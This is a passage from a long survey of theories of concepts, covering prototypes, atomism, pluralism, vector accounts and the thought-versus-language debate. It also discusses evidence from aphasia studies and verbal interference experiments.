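| Considered sorting | strong, where there is a definition | weak | strong | left to associated beliefs |
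| Inference | what follows by meaning | typical features | causes and explanations | left to associated beliefs |
| Fixing the extension | strong, where there is a definition | weak | weak | strong, if the link to the world holds up |
| Combination | strong | works for some phrases | no developed account | strong, with borrowed rules |
| Learning | strong | strong | disputed | possible, at least for natural kinds |
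| Sharing | fairly strong | weak | weak | strong |

Fodor's laws cover only lexical concepts. Laurence and Margolis point out that no law is likely to connect grandmothers whose grandchildren mostly married dentists with a symbol for them. Fodor therefore has to let complex concepts get their content from their parts, by the same rules definition theorists use. A prototype theorist could do the same by using prototypes only to settle what PET and FISH apply to, and counting anything that is both a pet and a fish as a pet fish. The argument from combination would then no longer favour atoms over prototypes, though prototypes are still a poor way to settle what PET applies to.

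### A core and a way of recognising things

Osherson and Smith proposed in 1981 that a concept has two components. The core determines what falls under the concept and combines with other concepts. The identification procedure, usually a prototype, lets people recognise things quickly. In a later example from Smith and his colleagues, people use clothing, hair and voice to identify someone's gender, while the core of the concept concerns sexual organs.

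This explains why people rate 8 a better example of an even number than 34 while insisting that both are simply even. It also allows for mistakes. If a nervous walker in the Amazon takes a vine for a snake, her identification procedure has led her to classify as a snake something that doesn't fit the core of SNAKE.

Osherson and Smith suggested that the core might be a definition. According to Smith and Medin, definition theorists had mostly been interested in the core anyway, so they could accept the evidence about typicality without giving up their view. But the split doesn't supply the missing definitions. Most people know smallpox only by its symptoms, if at all, and those symptoms are neither necessary nor sufficient for having the disease. These people have no definition to put in the core, but they can still think about smallpox.

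If the identification procedure is part of what makes a concept the concept it is, two people who disagree about the symptoms of measles have different concepts, so they aren't really disagreeing about measles. A theory could replace the definition as the core, which would explain why people call an altered raccoon a raccoon. But this would bring back the problem of holism, and theory theorists have no developed account of how theories combine.

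### An atom with other structures attached

Laurence and Margolis suggest making the core an atom. On this view, the core of CAT is a symbol without parts, which refers to cats because of its link to them. A prototype of cats and a set of beliefs about their hidden nature are attached to the symbol. People use the prototype for quick sorting and the beliefs for harder cases.

Theorists have wanted a concept's core to combine with other cores, fix reference, stay the same when beliefs change, and settle how difficult cases are categorized. An atom can do the first three if Fodor's account of reference, or something like it, is right. It can't settle difficult cases, because it contains no information with which to judge them. Laurence and Margolis reply that definitions and theories may do no better, since almost anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant to such a case.

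A harder question is which of the attached information belongs to the concept. People believe that birds fly and that birds are smarter than rocks, but only the first belief seems a plausible part of BIRD. Laurence and Margolis tentatively propose including structures that are important to psychological theory, such as those that everyone has or that people can't think without. But being shared by everyone isn't enough to make a belief part of the concept, because nearly everyone would agree that birds are smarter than rocks.

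If a concept is the knowledge that comes to mind by default, as Machery proposes, experiments can test which knowledge belongs to it. Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts* cites a study in which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou timed people as they checked whether a thing had a certain property. They confirmed that skunks stink about equally fast after a sentence about a skunk's smell and after one about a skunk under a willow. But they took longer to confirm that one can walk on a roof after a sentence about renovation than after one about a roof creaking under a repairman. So the smell of skunks seems to come to mind in any context, while the fact that one can walk on a roof seems to do so only when it is relevant.

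This test could separate a concept's standing information from everything else a person knows, but it wouldn't show that this information helps determine what the concept is about. Fodor could accept the result and say that people merely associate the smell with SKUNK. His disagreement with Laurence and Margolis would then be largely about whether to call a prototype part of the concept.

### Several concepts of cats

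Weiskopf (2008), in *The plurality of concepts*, defines concepts by what they do: they represent categories, take part in sorting and inference, and combine into larger thoughts. He argues that several kinds of mental structure do all this and that nothing makes one of them the real concept, so he denies that there is any such thing as *the* concept CAT.

His example is a woman called Amira, who remembers particular cats and has a prototype of cats in general. She also thinks that something inside cats makes them cats, and that purring depends on happiness. She never has all this in mind at once. The part she retrieves for a given task is one of her cat-concepts on that occasion.

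Weiskopf's evidence includes categories whose examples people rate by how close they come to an ideal. The ideal diet food, for instance, would have no calories, though a typical one has some. Tree experts count tall trees that aren't "weedy" as the best examples of trees, while novices go by what is typical. Causal beliefs can also override typical features. Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about categories in which one property caused three others. People thought that an object with all three effects but not the cause was probably not a member. When the cause was missing, they generally thought membership less likely the more effects the object had.

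Other experiments suggest that people switch between kinds of representation. Bruce Whittlesea and his colleagues found that people relied on remembered examples when asked which of two items shown side by side belonged to a category, but on general knowledge of the category when the items were in a column. Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman found that people who learned a category by classifying its members retained information about particular members, especially exceptional ones, while people who learned it by inferring missing properties formed something more like a prototype.

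These results show that people store and use several kinds of information about a category. They don't show that each kind is a separate concept, because Laurence and Margolis would expect the same results from one concept with several structures attached. It is also clearer that these structures affect sorting than that they can all combine. Weiskopf argues in *atomism pluralism and conceptual content* that bundles of features can contain other bundles, so they can combine when necessary.

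He also has to explain why Amira's prototype and her causal beliefs both count as concepts of *cats*. He could answer that both refer to cats, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they may not refer to the same animals, because a prototype covers typical cats and leaves out very unusual ones that a theory would include.

Weiskopf avoids this by giving each concept two kinds of content: what it refers to, and how it represents that thing. Similarly, a drawing of Walt can look like someone else. Someone who takes a ferret for a cat because it has most of the features in her cat prototype is mistaken, but she is right to apply CAT to a tailless cat, even if her concept represents cats as having tails. The prototype can therefore refer to all cats even though its features fit only some of them.

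But something other than the features must then make the concept refer to cats. Weiskopf leaves open what that is, and allows that a causal or lawlike link is the natural candidate. He can therefore accept Fodor's account of reference while rejecting his claim that concepts have no parts. This answers the objection about unity only if Fodor's account of reference, or a better one, works.

Amira also has to move between her concepts. If she recognises a cat by its shape and then infers that it had cat parents, she has moved from her prototype to her biological beliefs. This is easy if the same symbol occurs in both, but if the symbols are unrelated, she needs some way to connect them.

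Machery gives two tests for whether two pieces of information about a thing belong to different concepts. They do if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person doesn't let either judgement correct the other. Someone who associates grandmothers with grey hair may at first deny that a young-looking woman is a grandmother, but will change her mind on learning that the woman's daughter has a child, so by the second test she has one concept GRANDMOTHER. The people who told Tobia and colleagues that the liquid on Twin Earth both is and isn't water may have two concepts of water, if they gave both answers equal authority.

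Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique offer a way to keep one concept in such cases. CAT₁ and CAT₂ might be related senses of a single concept CAT, just as the word "book" can mean an object that weighs a kilogram or a story that two people have read in different editions. The comparison makes it less surprising that people move so easily between CAT₁ and CAT₂. But it doesn't explain what makes them senses of one concept. Being related isn't enough, since the meanings of the separate words "cat" and "kitten" are related too.

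### Should psychologists stop talking about concepts?

Machery agrees with Weiskopf that people have several very different representations of each category, but draws a more radical conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If concepts form a scientific kind, they share many properties besides the ones psychologists use to pick them out.
2. The things psychologists call concepts include prototypes, exemplars and theories.
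3. Prototypes, exemplars and theories share few such properties.
4. So concepts don't form a scientific kind.
5. Psychologists should drop a general term that doesn't name such a kind.
6. So they should drop "concept" and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

Gold meets the demand of the first premise, because people can pick it out by its colour and weight and then discover that all of it has the same melting point. Several critics think this standard is too strict for psychology, because it would exclude legitimate kinds in other sciences. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in different animals and differ greatly in construction, but biologists can still usefully generalise about them. In *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, Hampton (2010), among others, defends concepts as a kind of this sort, useful enough to keep in psychological models.

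An atomist would reject the second premise. *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts* (2010) suggests separating what makes a concept the concept it is from the structures people use with it. If prototypes and theories are only attached to concepts, differences between them don't show that concepts differ in kind. *The function and representation of concepts* (2010) objects that Machery's list leaves out other kinds of representation. That may be true, but a longer list would probably make concepts even less uniform.

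On the third premise, Machery holds that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories in different mental processes. Virtel, in *A Response to Machery's Response*, reports that he and Gualtiero Piccinini found too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in different processes, and that Machery answered by weakening his argument. Their doubt is reasonable, since prototype and exemplar models both sort things by calculating similarity. There is less reason to doubt that people use causal theories in different processes from either of these.

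The fifth premise seems the weakest. *Two uneliminated uses for concepts* (2010) argues that the term "concept" refers to an important class of things and helps guide research, even if no important generalisations hold for the whole class. Harnad (2010), in *Eliminating the "concept" concept*, agrees with Machery, but wants to replace concepts with innate and learned detectors of categories, together with category names that combine into propositions. Those names would do much of what philosophers want concepts to do.

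Machery's conclusion also matters less for thoughts than for stored knowledge. He denies that concepts are parts of thoughts, but Weiskopf replies in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that much of Machery's own theory assumes they are. The thought that birds fly and the thought that birds lay eggs still have something in common, and psychologists who gave up the word "concept" would need another word for it.

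### Concepts as vectors

Piantadosi and colleagues propose that one kind of representation can do all these jobs. They argue that a human concept is a vector, an ordered list of perhaps thousands or millions of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space. Their proposal builds on work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who placed items in a space so that the distances between them matched people's judgements of similarity. His method arranges colours in a circle when applied to judgements about pairs of colours.

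Typicality then depends on distance. In an invented example with only two dimensions, BIRD is at (3, 4), ROBIN at (3, 5) and PENGUIN at (6, 8). ROBIN is 1 unit from BIRD and PENGUIN is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away, so robins are the better example. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) describes an older theory by Peter Gärdenfors, in which concepts are regions and the dimensions stand for qualities such as colour, shape or size. In the proposal of Piantadosi and colleagues, a single number in the list needn't stand for anything.

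Distances don't explain how concepts combine into thoughts. For that, Piantadosi and colleagues use *binding*, an operation that joins two vectors so that either can be recovered with the help of the other. One method multiplies the vectors number by number. With invented vectors of only four numbers, the fact that George Washington was born in Virginia could be stored like this:

VIRGINIA = (1, −1, 1, −1)

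WASHINGTON = (1, 1, −1, −1)

VIRGINIA ⊙ WASHINGTON = (1, −1, −1, 1)

To find out where Washington was born, one divides the result by WASHINGTON, again number by number, and gets (1, −1, 1, −1), which is VIRGINIA. Adding vectors together stores several facts at once:

y = (VIRGINIA ⊙ WASHINGTON) + (TEXAS ⊙ JOHNSON)

Dividing y by JOHNSON gives TEXAS plus a leftover from the other fact. If the vectors are long and random, the leftover almost certainly won't resemble anything in memory, so TEXAS is easy to identify as the nearest match.

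The same method can represent who loves whom. (LOVER ⊙ JOHN) + (LOVED ⊙ MARY) is a different vector from (LOVER ⊙ MARY) + (LOVED ⊙ JOHN), whereas an unordered set of features can't distinguish the two thoughts. Vectors can therefore have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. Fodor could still object that this format allows thought to be systematic without explaining why it always is, because a system of vectors might be able to represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

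The two halves of the proposal also conflict. Binding works best with random vectors, but random vectors are all about equally far apart, so ROBIN would be no closer to BIRD than CARBURETTOR is. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that people store one vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, such as judging similarity or combining concepts. This resembles the hybrid theories, with a single stored item supporting several kinds of processing, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

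Even if vector accounts of concepts succeed, the claim that concepts are vectors is mainly about format. A vector can encode a prototype, a definition or a causal model, and a random vector assigned to CAT has no meaningful parts, much like one of Fodor's atoms. So the claim doesn't settle which of these a concept is.

Piantadosi and colleagues explain content by conceptual role. They use the idea behind Church encoding, that symbols get meaning from what a system does with them, and think we may know what a postage stamp is through its relations to letters, payment and delivery. That brings back the problem of holism, since two people's vectors will stand in somewhat different relations. Distances alone also don't determine what a space is about. Rotating the whole space would change every vector but leave every distance the same, so the distances don't connect any particular point with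 birds.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) illustrates this limit. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people for short personal definitions and used a language-processing model to turn each definition into a vector. The vectors predicted with 63% accuracy what individuals would count as falling under a concept. Guessing would give 50%, and the ceiling was about 89% because people were not fully consistent in their own answers. But Durstewitz and Buehler assume that a word expresses the same concept for everyone who defines it, so the distances between vectors measure how people's conceptions differ without explaining what makes them conceptions of the same thing.

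Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that learning from images and action as well as words could connect vectors more closely to the world. A vector for COW might then respond reliably to cows, but it would also respond to some horses on dark nights. The theory would need to explain why those responses are mistakes.

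## Arguments that thought comes before language, and the reverse

Even a complete account of BIRD would leave open whether the word "bird" gets its meaning from that concept. Researchers often say that conceptual knowledge underlies language, but this can mean at least three things:

- Words get their content from concepts. "Bird" means what it does because English speakers use it to express BIRD.
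- Children have concepts before they have words for them.
- Adults use their concepts when they understand speech.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A child who hears "carburettor" in a garage may form the concept only because she heard the word and wondered what the thing was for. The word could still mean what it does because mechanics use it to express the concept CARBURETTOR. A baby may think about birds long before she can talk, and this may help her work out what adults are saying, even if the meaning of "bird" depends entirely on how English speakers use it. And adults who hear "bird" may call up what they know about birds, however the word got its meaning. Evidence from patients with brain damage therefore bears mainly on how adults understand speech.

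The phrase "conceptual knowledge" is also ambiguous. Fodor accepted that words get their content from concepts, but he denied that knowledge about birds makes up the concept BIRD. On his view, a woman who forgot nearly everything she knew about birds could still mean *bird* by "bird", as long as she kept a symbol with the right link to birds. A prototype theorist who agrees that words get their content from concepts would say that she had lost most of what the word expresses.

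### Learning a first language

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that nobody could learn a first language without already having an inner one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a language, a child has to learn what its words apply to.
2. She does this by testing hypotheses of the form "'is a chair' is true of a thing if and only if the thing is G".
3. To form the right hypothesis, she needs an expression G that applies to just the things "is a chair" applies to.
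4. G can't belong to the language she is learning, and she has no other spoken language.
5. So G belongs to an inner language that she has already.

A child might guess that "chair" applies to anything people sit on, then drop the guess when her father calls the sofa something else. She could not make the guess without some way of representing sitting.

Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Augustine described his own childhood as if he had been a visitor to a foreign country who already had a language, just not the local one. Fodor replied that Augustine was right.

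Like Fodor's case for innate concepts, the argument assumes that all such learning is hypothesis testing. If a child can form a new mental symbol on hearing a new noun, and that symbol then becomes linked to cats, as Margolis proposed, she can acquire the word and the concept together. She would still need some thoughts before she had any words, since she has to notice the animal and remember its shape, but she wouldn't need an inner translation of every word she will ever learn.

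A common objection to the language of thought theory is that it leads to a regress. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, distinguish versions about how people learn a language, how they understand it and how it gets its meaning. If an inner language explains how a child learns English, something must explain how she learned the inner language. If the explanation is another language, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. If it is something else, that might also explain how she learns English, and the inner language would be unnecessary. The philosopher Simon Blackburn thought that such arguments "destroy" any theory on which words get their meaning by translation into an inner medium.

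Fodor answered the version of the objection about learning by saying that the inner language is innate. That doesn't answer the version about understanding, because he admitted that people do in some sense understand their inner language. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they don't understand it the way they understand English. Perhaps a person who understands the word "cat" has to represent that it applies to cats. But she thinks with the mental symbol CAT, without hearing or interpreting it. She "understands" CAT, if at all, only in the sense that her thinking fits what the symbol means.

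This stops the regress, but it raises the question of why people couldn't use "cat" in the same way, without interpreting it. Fodor's answer was that English is learned and the inner language isn't. Laurence and Margolis point out that this changes the subject from understanding back to learning. They reply instead that the objection works only if explaining language is the sole reason to believe in a language of thought, and that there are other reasons. The behavior of people and animals depends on how they represent their surroundings, not just on what is in front of them. People can reason about situations they have never met. And many mental processes seem to rearrange parts of representations, which is possible only if representations have parts.

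In *The language of thought and natural language understanding*, Knowles (1998) rejected this reply and defended using an inner language to explain how people understand speech. Margolis and Laurence (1999) stood by their position in *Where the Regress Argument Still Goes Wrong*.

Their reply defends the language of thought, but it doesn't show that words get their content from it. As they say, one could explain the meaning of words by their public use and that of mental symbols by their role in thinking. Anyone who puts thought first needs a reason to treat words and mental symbols differently. The best one, which they take from Fodor, is that birds cause thoughts of birds more reliably than they cause anyone to say "bird", because speaking is usually voluntary. This is a good reason only for someone who already believes that content comes from lawlike links to the world.

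### What sentences leave unsaid

In 2001 Fodor tried to settle the matter by appealing to compositionality. Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, examines his argument, which has these steps:

1. Either sentences get their content from thoughts or thoughts get theirs from sentences.
2. Whichever has content first must be compositional, because nothing else explains productivity and systematicity.
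3. The content of a sentence is the thought it expresses.
4. If language were compositional, a sentence would have a part for every part of that thought.
5. Many sentences don't.
6. So language isn't compositional, and thought has content first.

Fodor's example was a speaker who says "it is three o'clock" when someone asks her the time one afternoon. Her thought is that it is three in the afternoon, here and now, but no word in the sentence stands for the afternoon or the place. She could use the same sentence at three in the morning. Fodor held that a thought can't leave out part of its content in this way, because a thought just is its content.

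Krempel objects that this undercuts Fodor's own case for a language of thought. Fodor had argued that speakers can produce and understand endlessly many sentences because language is compositional, and that thought, which is also productive, must be compositional for the same reason. In 1988 he and Pylyshyn had written that English must "beyond any serious doubt" be compositional to some serious extent. If English isn't compositional, then either compositionality isn't needed to explain productivity or the productivity of English has no explanation.

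Fodor later suggested that language only seems productive and systematic because it expresses thoughts that really are. Krempel doubts that this is enough. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" seem related because they share words and grammar, not only because the corresponding thoughts share concepts. She also points out that if every thought were a single unstructured symbol, each could match its content perfectly and leave nothing out, but thought would not be compositional.

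Krempel's main objection is that Fodor's argument is circular. Fodor says that a sentence's content is the thought it expresses, and that a thought is its own content. Krempel thinks both statements assume that thought has content first, which is what Fodor set out to prove. The objection is convincing against the second statement but less clearly so against the first, because someone who puts language first could agree that a sentence and a thought share a content and disagree only about which explains the other. But Fodor's example would not persuade that person, who could say that the speaker's concept AFTERNOON gets its content from the word "afternoon", which the speaker knows but had no need to say.

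Fodor's opponents can also reject his third step. Many philosophers distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker asserts with it. Anyone who knows English understands "it is three o'clock" without knowing when or where someone said it, and that meaning may well come from the words and their arrangement. On this view, a sentence's content often differs from that of the thought it expresses, an idea Fodor called "preposterous". Others hold that the sentence has unpronounced parts for "here" and "now". Fodor thought such hidden structure belongs to the thought, not to English.

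The philosopher Lenny Clapp argued in 2012 that thoughts, like sentences, leave out some of what determines whether they are true. A child who has never heard of time zones can think that it is three o'clock. Her thought is true only if it is three where she is, but it is hard to believe the thought contains a concept of her time zone. If such omissions show that language isn't compositional, they show the same about thought, so Fodor's test can't establish that either comes first.

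Krempel replies that Clapp takes a thought's content to be the conditions under which it is true, whereas Fodor identified the content with the thought itself. That may be what Fodor said in 2001, but it fits badly with the rest of his theory. If a concept's content is what the concept refers to, the content of a thought made of concepts should at least determine when the thought is true. Clapp's objection therefore seems stronger than Krempel allows.

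Ambiguity better supports the view that thought comes first. "Everyone loves someone" can mean that each person loves somebody or other, or that everybody loves the same person. A speaker normally knows which she has in mind, so her thought is presumably not ambiguous in the same way. Speakers' intentions also help explain non-literal uses of words. These facts suggest that thoughts settle what someone means by a sentence on a particular occasion, but they don't show that thoughts gave the words their ordinary meanings.

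### Meaning as public use

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings him one. Someone who knows how the two men use the word seems to know what it means, without knowing what goes through their minds. Wittgenstein also doubted that an inner object could give a word its meaning. People can take a drawing of a cube as a solid box, a wire frame or three boards meeting at a corner, and they can take a mental image in different ways too. The drawing stands for one of these because of how people use it. If a mental image also depends on use to stand for something, we might as well explain the word by its own use.

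Michael Dummett applied a similar argument to first languages. An English speaker who is learning Italian may understand "gatto" by translating it as "cat". Dummett warned against supposing that she understands "cat" by translating it into a mental language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that an image in her mind would not help, because something would have to explain what ties the image to the concept. He also held that understanding must be visible in how people use words. If meaning depended on something hidden in each speaker, people could only have faith that others meant the same as they did.

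The best reply to the point about images is that people don't examine their own mental symbols and wonder how to interpret them. On Fodor's theory, CAT is a concept of cats because it is linked to cats, however the thinker interprets it. Speakers don't have to rely on faith either, because they only need to match words with concepts reliably, and they can have ordinary evidence that they do.

A theory of use also has to describe use without presupposing meaning. If the description is that people use "triangle" to sort triangles, Fodor can repeat his objection that the same sorting fits TRILATERAL. If it is that they use the word to talk about triangles, it assumes what the theory was meant to explain. The theory also has to explain how people understand sentences that nobody has used before, and the natural explanation is that they combine representations. Still, Dummett was right that a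 mental symbol needs an account of its meaning as much as a word does. The reply to him depends on that account, and Fodor's has serious problems.

Some philosophers have also used Wittgenstein's argument against private languages to attack the language of thought. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes him as describing a language whose words refer to the speaker's "immediate, private, sensations", whereas a word in the language of thought such as BIRD refers to birds, which anybody can see.

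### Belief and the possibility of error

Donald Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature without language has no beliefs at all:

1. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between true and false belief.
3. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp that difference.
4. So only a creature that interprets speech has beliefs.

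Since Davidson thought that desires and other attitudes depend on belief, it would follow that a creature without language has no thoughts, and so no concepts. He held the third premise because he thought the idea of a public truth, independent of what any one person thinks, arises only when people try to make sense of one another. He later supported the first premise with the example of surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and Davidson took this surprise to involve noticing that the man's earlier belief was false.

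The first premise is the weakest. A dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place and then tries somewhere else has corrected a mistake. To do this, it must represent where the bone is and be able to change that representation, but it doesn't have to represent its own belief as false. The man's surprise could also come from a clash between what he expected and what he found. The third premise can also be tested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports strong evidence from animals and infants that at least some understanding of other minds doesn't need language.

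Davidson had another argument, which doesn't depend on the concept of belief. People say that a dog knows its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, does the dog also know that Mr Smith is home? Davidson thought we had no idea how to settle this. He raised the same difficulty about a man who silently chooses an apple over a pear, since repeated choices never show exactly how the man is thinking of the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that speech doesn't remove the difficulty, because what a person says can also be interpreted in more than one way. The dog example shows that English sentences may describe a dog's thoughts badly, but not that the dog has no thoughts.

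### Concepts as moves in a practice of giving reasons

In a story published in 1956, Wilfrid Sellars imagined people who talk about public objects and about what they say to one another, but have no idea of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that his neighbours act intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that events resembling speech go on inside them. On this account, the concept of a thought began as a theoretical concept, like ELECTRON, with speech as its model.

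Sellars's story about Jones explains how people might have come to think about thoughts, not how they came to have them. Jones's neighbours had thoughts before he came up with his theory, just as electrons existed before physics. Sellars agreed that thoughts cause speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who accept something like a language of thought. But he denied that inner events have a kind of meaning we could understand without starting from the meaning of words.

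Robert Brandom developed Sellars's ideas into a theory of concepts in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, having a concept means being able to take part in a public practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says "that's a bird" commits herself to its being an animal, gives up the right to call it a bat, and must give a reason if anyone challenges her. Other speakers keep track of these commitments. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things responds as reliably as a person does, but it has not claimed that anything is red, because it treats nothing as following from what it says.

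Brandom is right that a theory of what it is to have a concept needs more than reliable response, but inference doesn't obviously need a public practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes birds that store food in thousands of places, in some cases more than 10,000 in a season. Members of one species recover perishable food first, and change their strategy when a favourite food starts to spoil faster. Birds that have stolen from others move their own stores if another bird saw them hide the food. These birds seem to combine information about place, time, food and onlookers, which no thermometer or trained parrot does. Brandom could correctly reply that the birds don't give reasons or hold one another to account, but he would then need to show why a thinker must do so to have any concepts at all, and not only the ones people use in argument.

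His theory also brings back the problem of holism, because two speakers rarely agree on everything that follows from "that's a bird". And keeping track of what someone has committed herself to looks like a way of thinking about her. Brandom answers that people can first treat one another as committed in practice, for example by punishing those who break their word, and only later put this into words. But even that seems to require representing who said what.

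Another view is that thought comes first in some cases and language in others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people do some of their thinking in the language they speak. Part of his evidence is that people seem to hear themselves talking silently. This is weak evidence, because the silent sentence might only express a thought the person already had in another form. A better test is whether people who have lost language can still think, and whether having a word for a concept changes what people can do with it.

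## Evidence from aphasia, dementia, infants and verbal labels

If people do some of their thinking in the language they speak, losing that language should make some thinking impossible. Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, lets researchers test this. One patient who fails a language test but passes a reasoning test proves little, because the reasoning test may be easier. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which another patient passes the language test but fails the reasoning test. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, so the two abilities must depend at least partly on different processes.

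Patients who have lost both language and reasoning provide weaker evidence than those who have lost only one, because a stroke often damages neighbouring areas with different functions. Even a clear double dissociation in adults doesn't show how they acquired the two abilities. Someone might need language to learn to reason and then be able to reason without it.

### Logic in two men with severe aphasia

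Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave healthy adults three kinds of reasoning task in a brain scanner:

- In the induction task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. After eight problems with the same rule, they learned what it was and applied it to two more lists.
- In the deduction task, they judged whether a conclusion followed. An easy problem said that a block isn't yellow if it is large, and that it is large, so it isn't yellow. A hard one kept the first premise but said that the block is yellow, so it isn't large. Half the problems used nonsense words.
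- In the matrix task, they picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. The easy version needed hardly any reasoning.

The language areas vary slightly in location from person to person, so Kean and colleagues located them in each participant by finding where reading sentences produced more activity than reading lists of nonsense words. They then measured how much more active these areas became when the reasoning got harder.

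| Comparison | People | Extra activity in the language areas (% signal change) |
|---|---|---|
| reading sentences rather than nonsense words | 29 | 1.55 |
| finding a rule rather than applying it | 17 | 0.26 |
| hard rather than easy deductions | 23 | −0.04 |
| hard rather than easy patterns | 17 | 0.15 |

Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. Finding a rule had a reliable but small effect, and the language areas were no more active during this task than when people read nonsense words. Induction and the matrix task strongly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Hard deductions engaged other areas in the frontal and parietal lobes.

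Harder deduction problems did not activate the language areas more than easy ones did. Both kinds activated these areas about as much as ordinary sentences, because people had to read them. The result therefore does not show that people could have solved the problems without these areas.

The two patients, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), had extensive damage to the language areas. Neither could reliably tell from a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin" who had splashed whom. On a paper version of the induction task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing patterns, S.A. solved 25 of the 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could also use gestures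 or sketches to explain the rules they had found.

These two patients show that some people can do this kind of reasoning with very little grammar, but not that the same is true of all reasoning. Neither man attempted the verbal deductions, and completing patterns involves both induction and deduction. S.A. had also taken part in research for more than three decades, so he had time to find other ways of solving problems. The scans make this an unlikely explanation for his induction, because healthy adults hardly used their language areas for induction either.

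### Sorting things without naming them

Gary Lupyan has argued that words help people sort things when only one feature matters. To pick out yellow things, a person has to ignore that a lemon is a fruit and a canary is a bird, and keeping the word "yellow" in mind may help. Picking out animals should need less help from words, because animals have so much in common. Lupyan found that a distracting verbal task made people worse at sorting by a single feature, while a distracting visual task did not. He and Daniel Mirman later found that people with aphasia had particular trouble with single-feature categories, especially if they were bad at naming pictures.

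In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat the finding about aphasia. Eleven people with aphasia, nine healthy older adults and 13 people with Parkinson's disease saw 20 pictures at a time and chose those that fitted a description, such as "objects that hold water". The aphasia group was right 95% of the time for both kinds of category, and the healthy group 97% of the time overall.

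Many of these patients could still name most pictures, so Benn and colleagues recruited five men who could name hardly any. The men saw one picture at a time and answered yes or no.

| Patient | Pictures named, out of 60 | Correct when members share many features | Correct when they share one or a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 88% | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 77% | 79% |
| 3 | 11 | 91% | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 96% | 95% |
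| 5 | 4 | 96% | 91% |

As a group, the patients with aphasia did worse than 15 healthy people, who averaged 98%. Their accuracy also fell more for categories with few shared features, as Lupyan would predict. Patient 2 did especially badly, given that answering "no" to every picture would have been right 50% to 67% of the time. But the two men who could name the fewest pictures sorted best, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people without aphasia. So sorting a thing does not require being able to produce its name.

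The experiment still involved language, because an experimenter read each description aloud, and patients 4 and 5 must have understood most of them. A scan of 14 healthy adults doing the same task partly addresses this problem. After they had read the description, their language areas responded no more to sorting pictures than to reading nonsense words, regardless of the kind of category. Benn and colleagues suggest that patients who sort badly have damage to nearby areas that control attention. That would explain patient 2's results, but they did not test the patients' attention.

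Words may still help with categories whose members have nothing visible in common. Benn and colleagues cite a study by Peter Langland-Hassan and others in which, compared with healthy adults, people with aphasia were slower and less accurate with abstract categories than with concrete ones. One abstract category was things to do with predicting, which included a weather forecaster and a fortune-teller. Benn and colleagues also accept that learning a word affects how children, and to some extent adults, learn a new category. Their own experiments used only categories that people already knew.

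### Correlations and verbal interference

Several studies of larger groups have found that the worse people's aphasia is, the worse they tend to reason. Kean and colleagues answer that the areas for language and reasoning are close together, so a large stroke is likely to damage both. This is a good reason not to infer from the correlation that reasoning depends on language. But the cases of S.A. and G.S. don't show how most people reason, and words could help most people reason even if nobody needs them to.

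Researchers can test the role of language in healthy people with verbal interference. Participants repeat syllables or numbers aloud while doing another task, which is meant to stop them talking to themselves. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* describes a well-known example. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), and Russian speakers seem to see a bigger difference between the two than English speakers do. Jonathan Winawer and his colleagues found that this difference between the two groups disappeared under verbal interference. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* reports that other differences between speakers of different languages, such as how they treat motion, often disappear in the same way.

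These results suggest that adults silently use words even in tasks that don't call for them. They also suggest that words add to the way people perceive colour, because blocking them leaves Russian and English speakers much alike. But repeating syllables could disrupt more than language. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* points out that talking on a phone can impair driving as much as being drunk, though nobody thinks driving depends on language. Kean and colleagues therefore want every experiment to include an equally difficult non-verbal distraction. They add that repeating syllables mostly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech, rather than those for grammar and word meaning. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* found that researchers also use very different versions of the task, which makes conflicting results hard to compare.

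### When knowledge of things and words fails together

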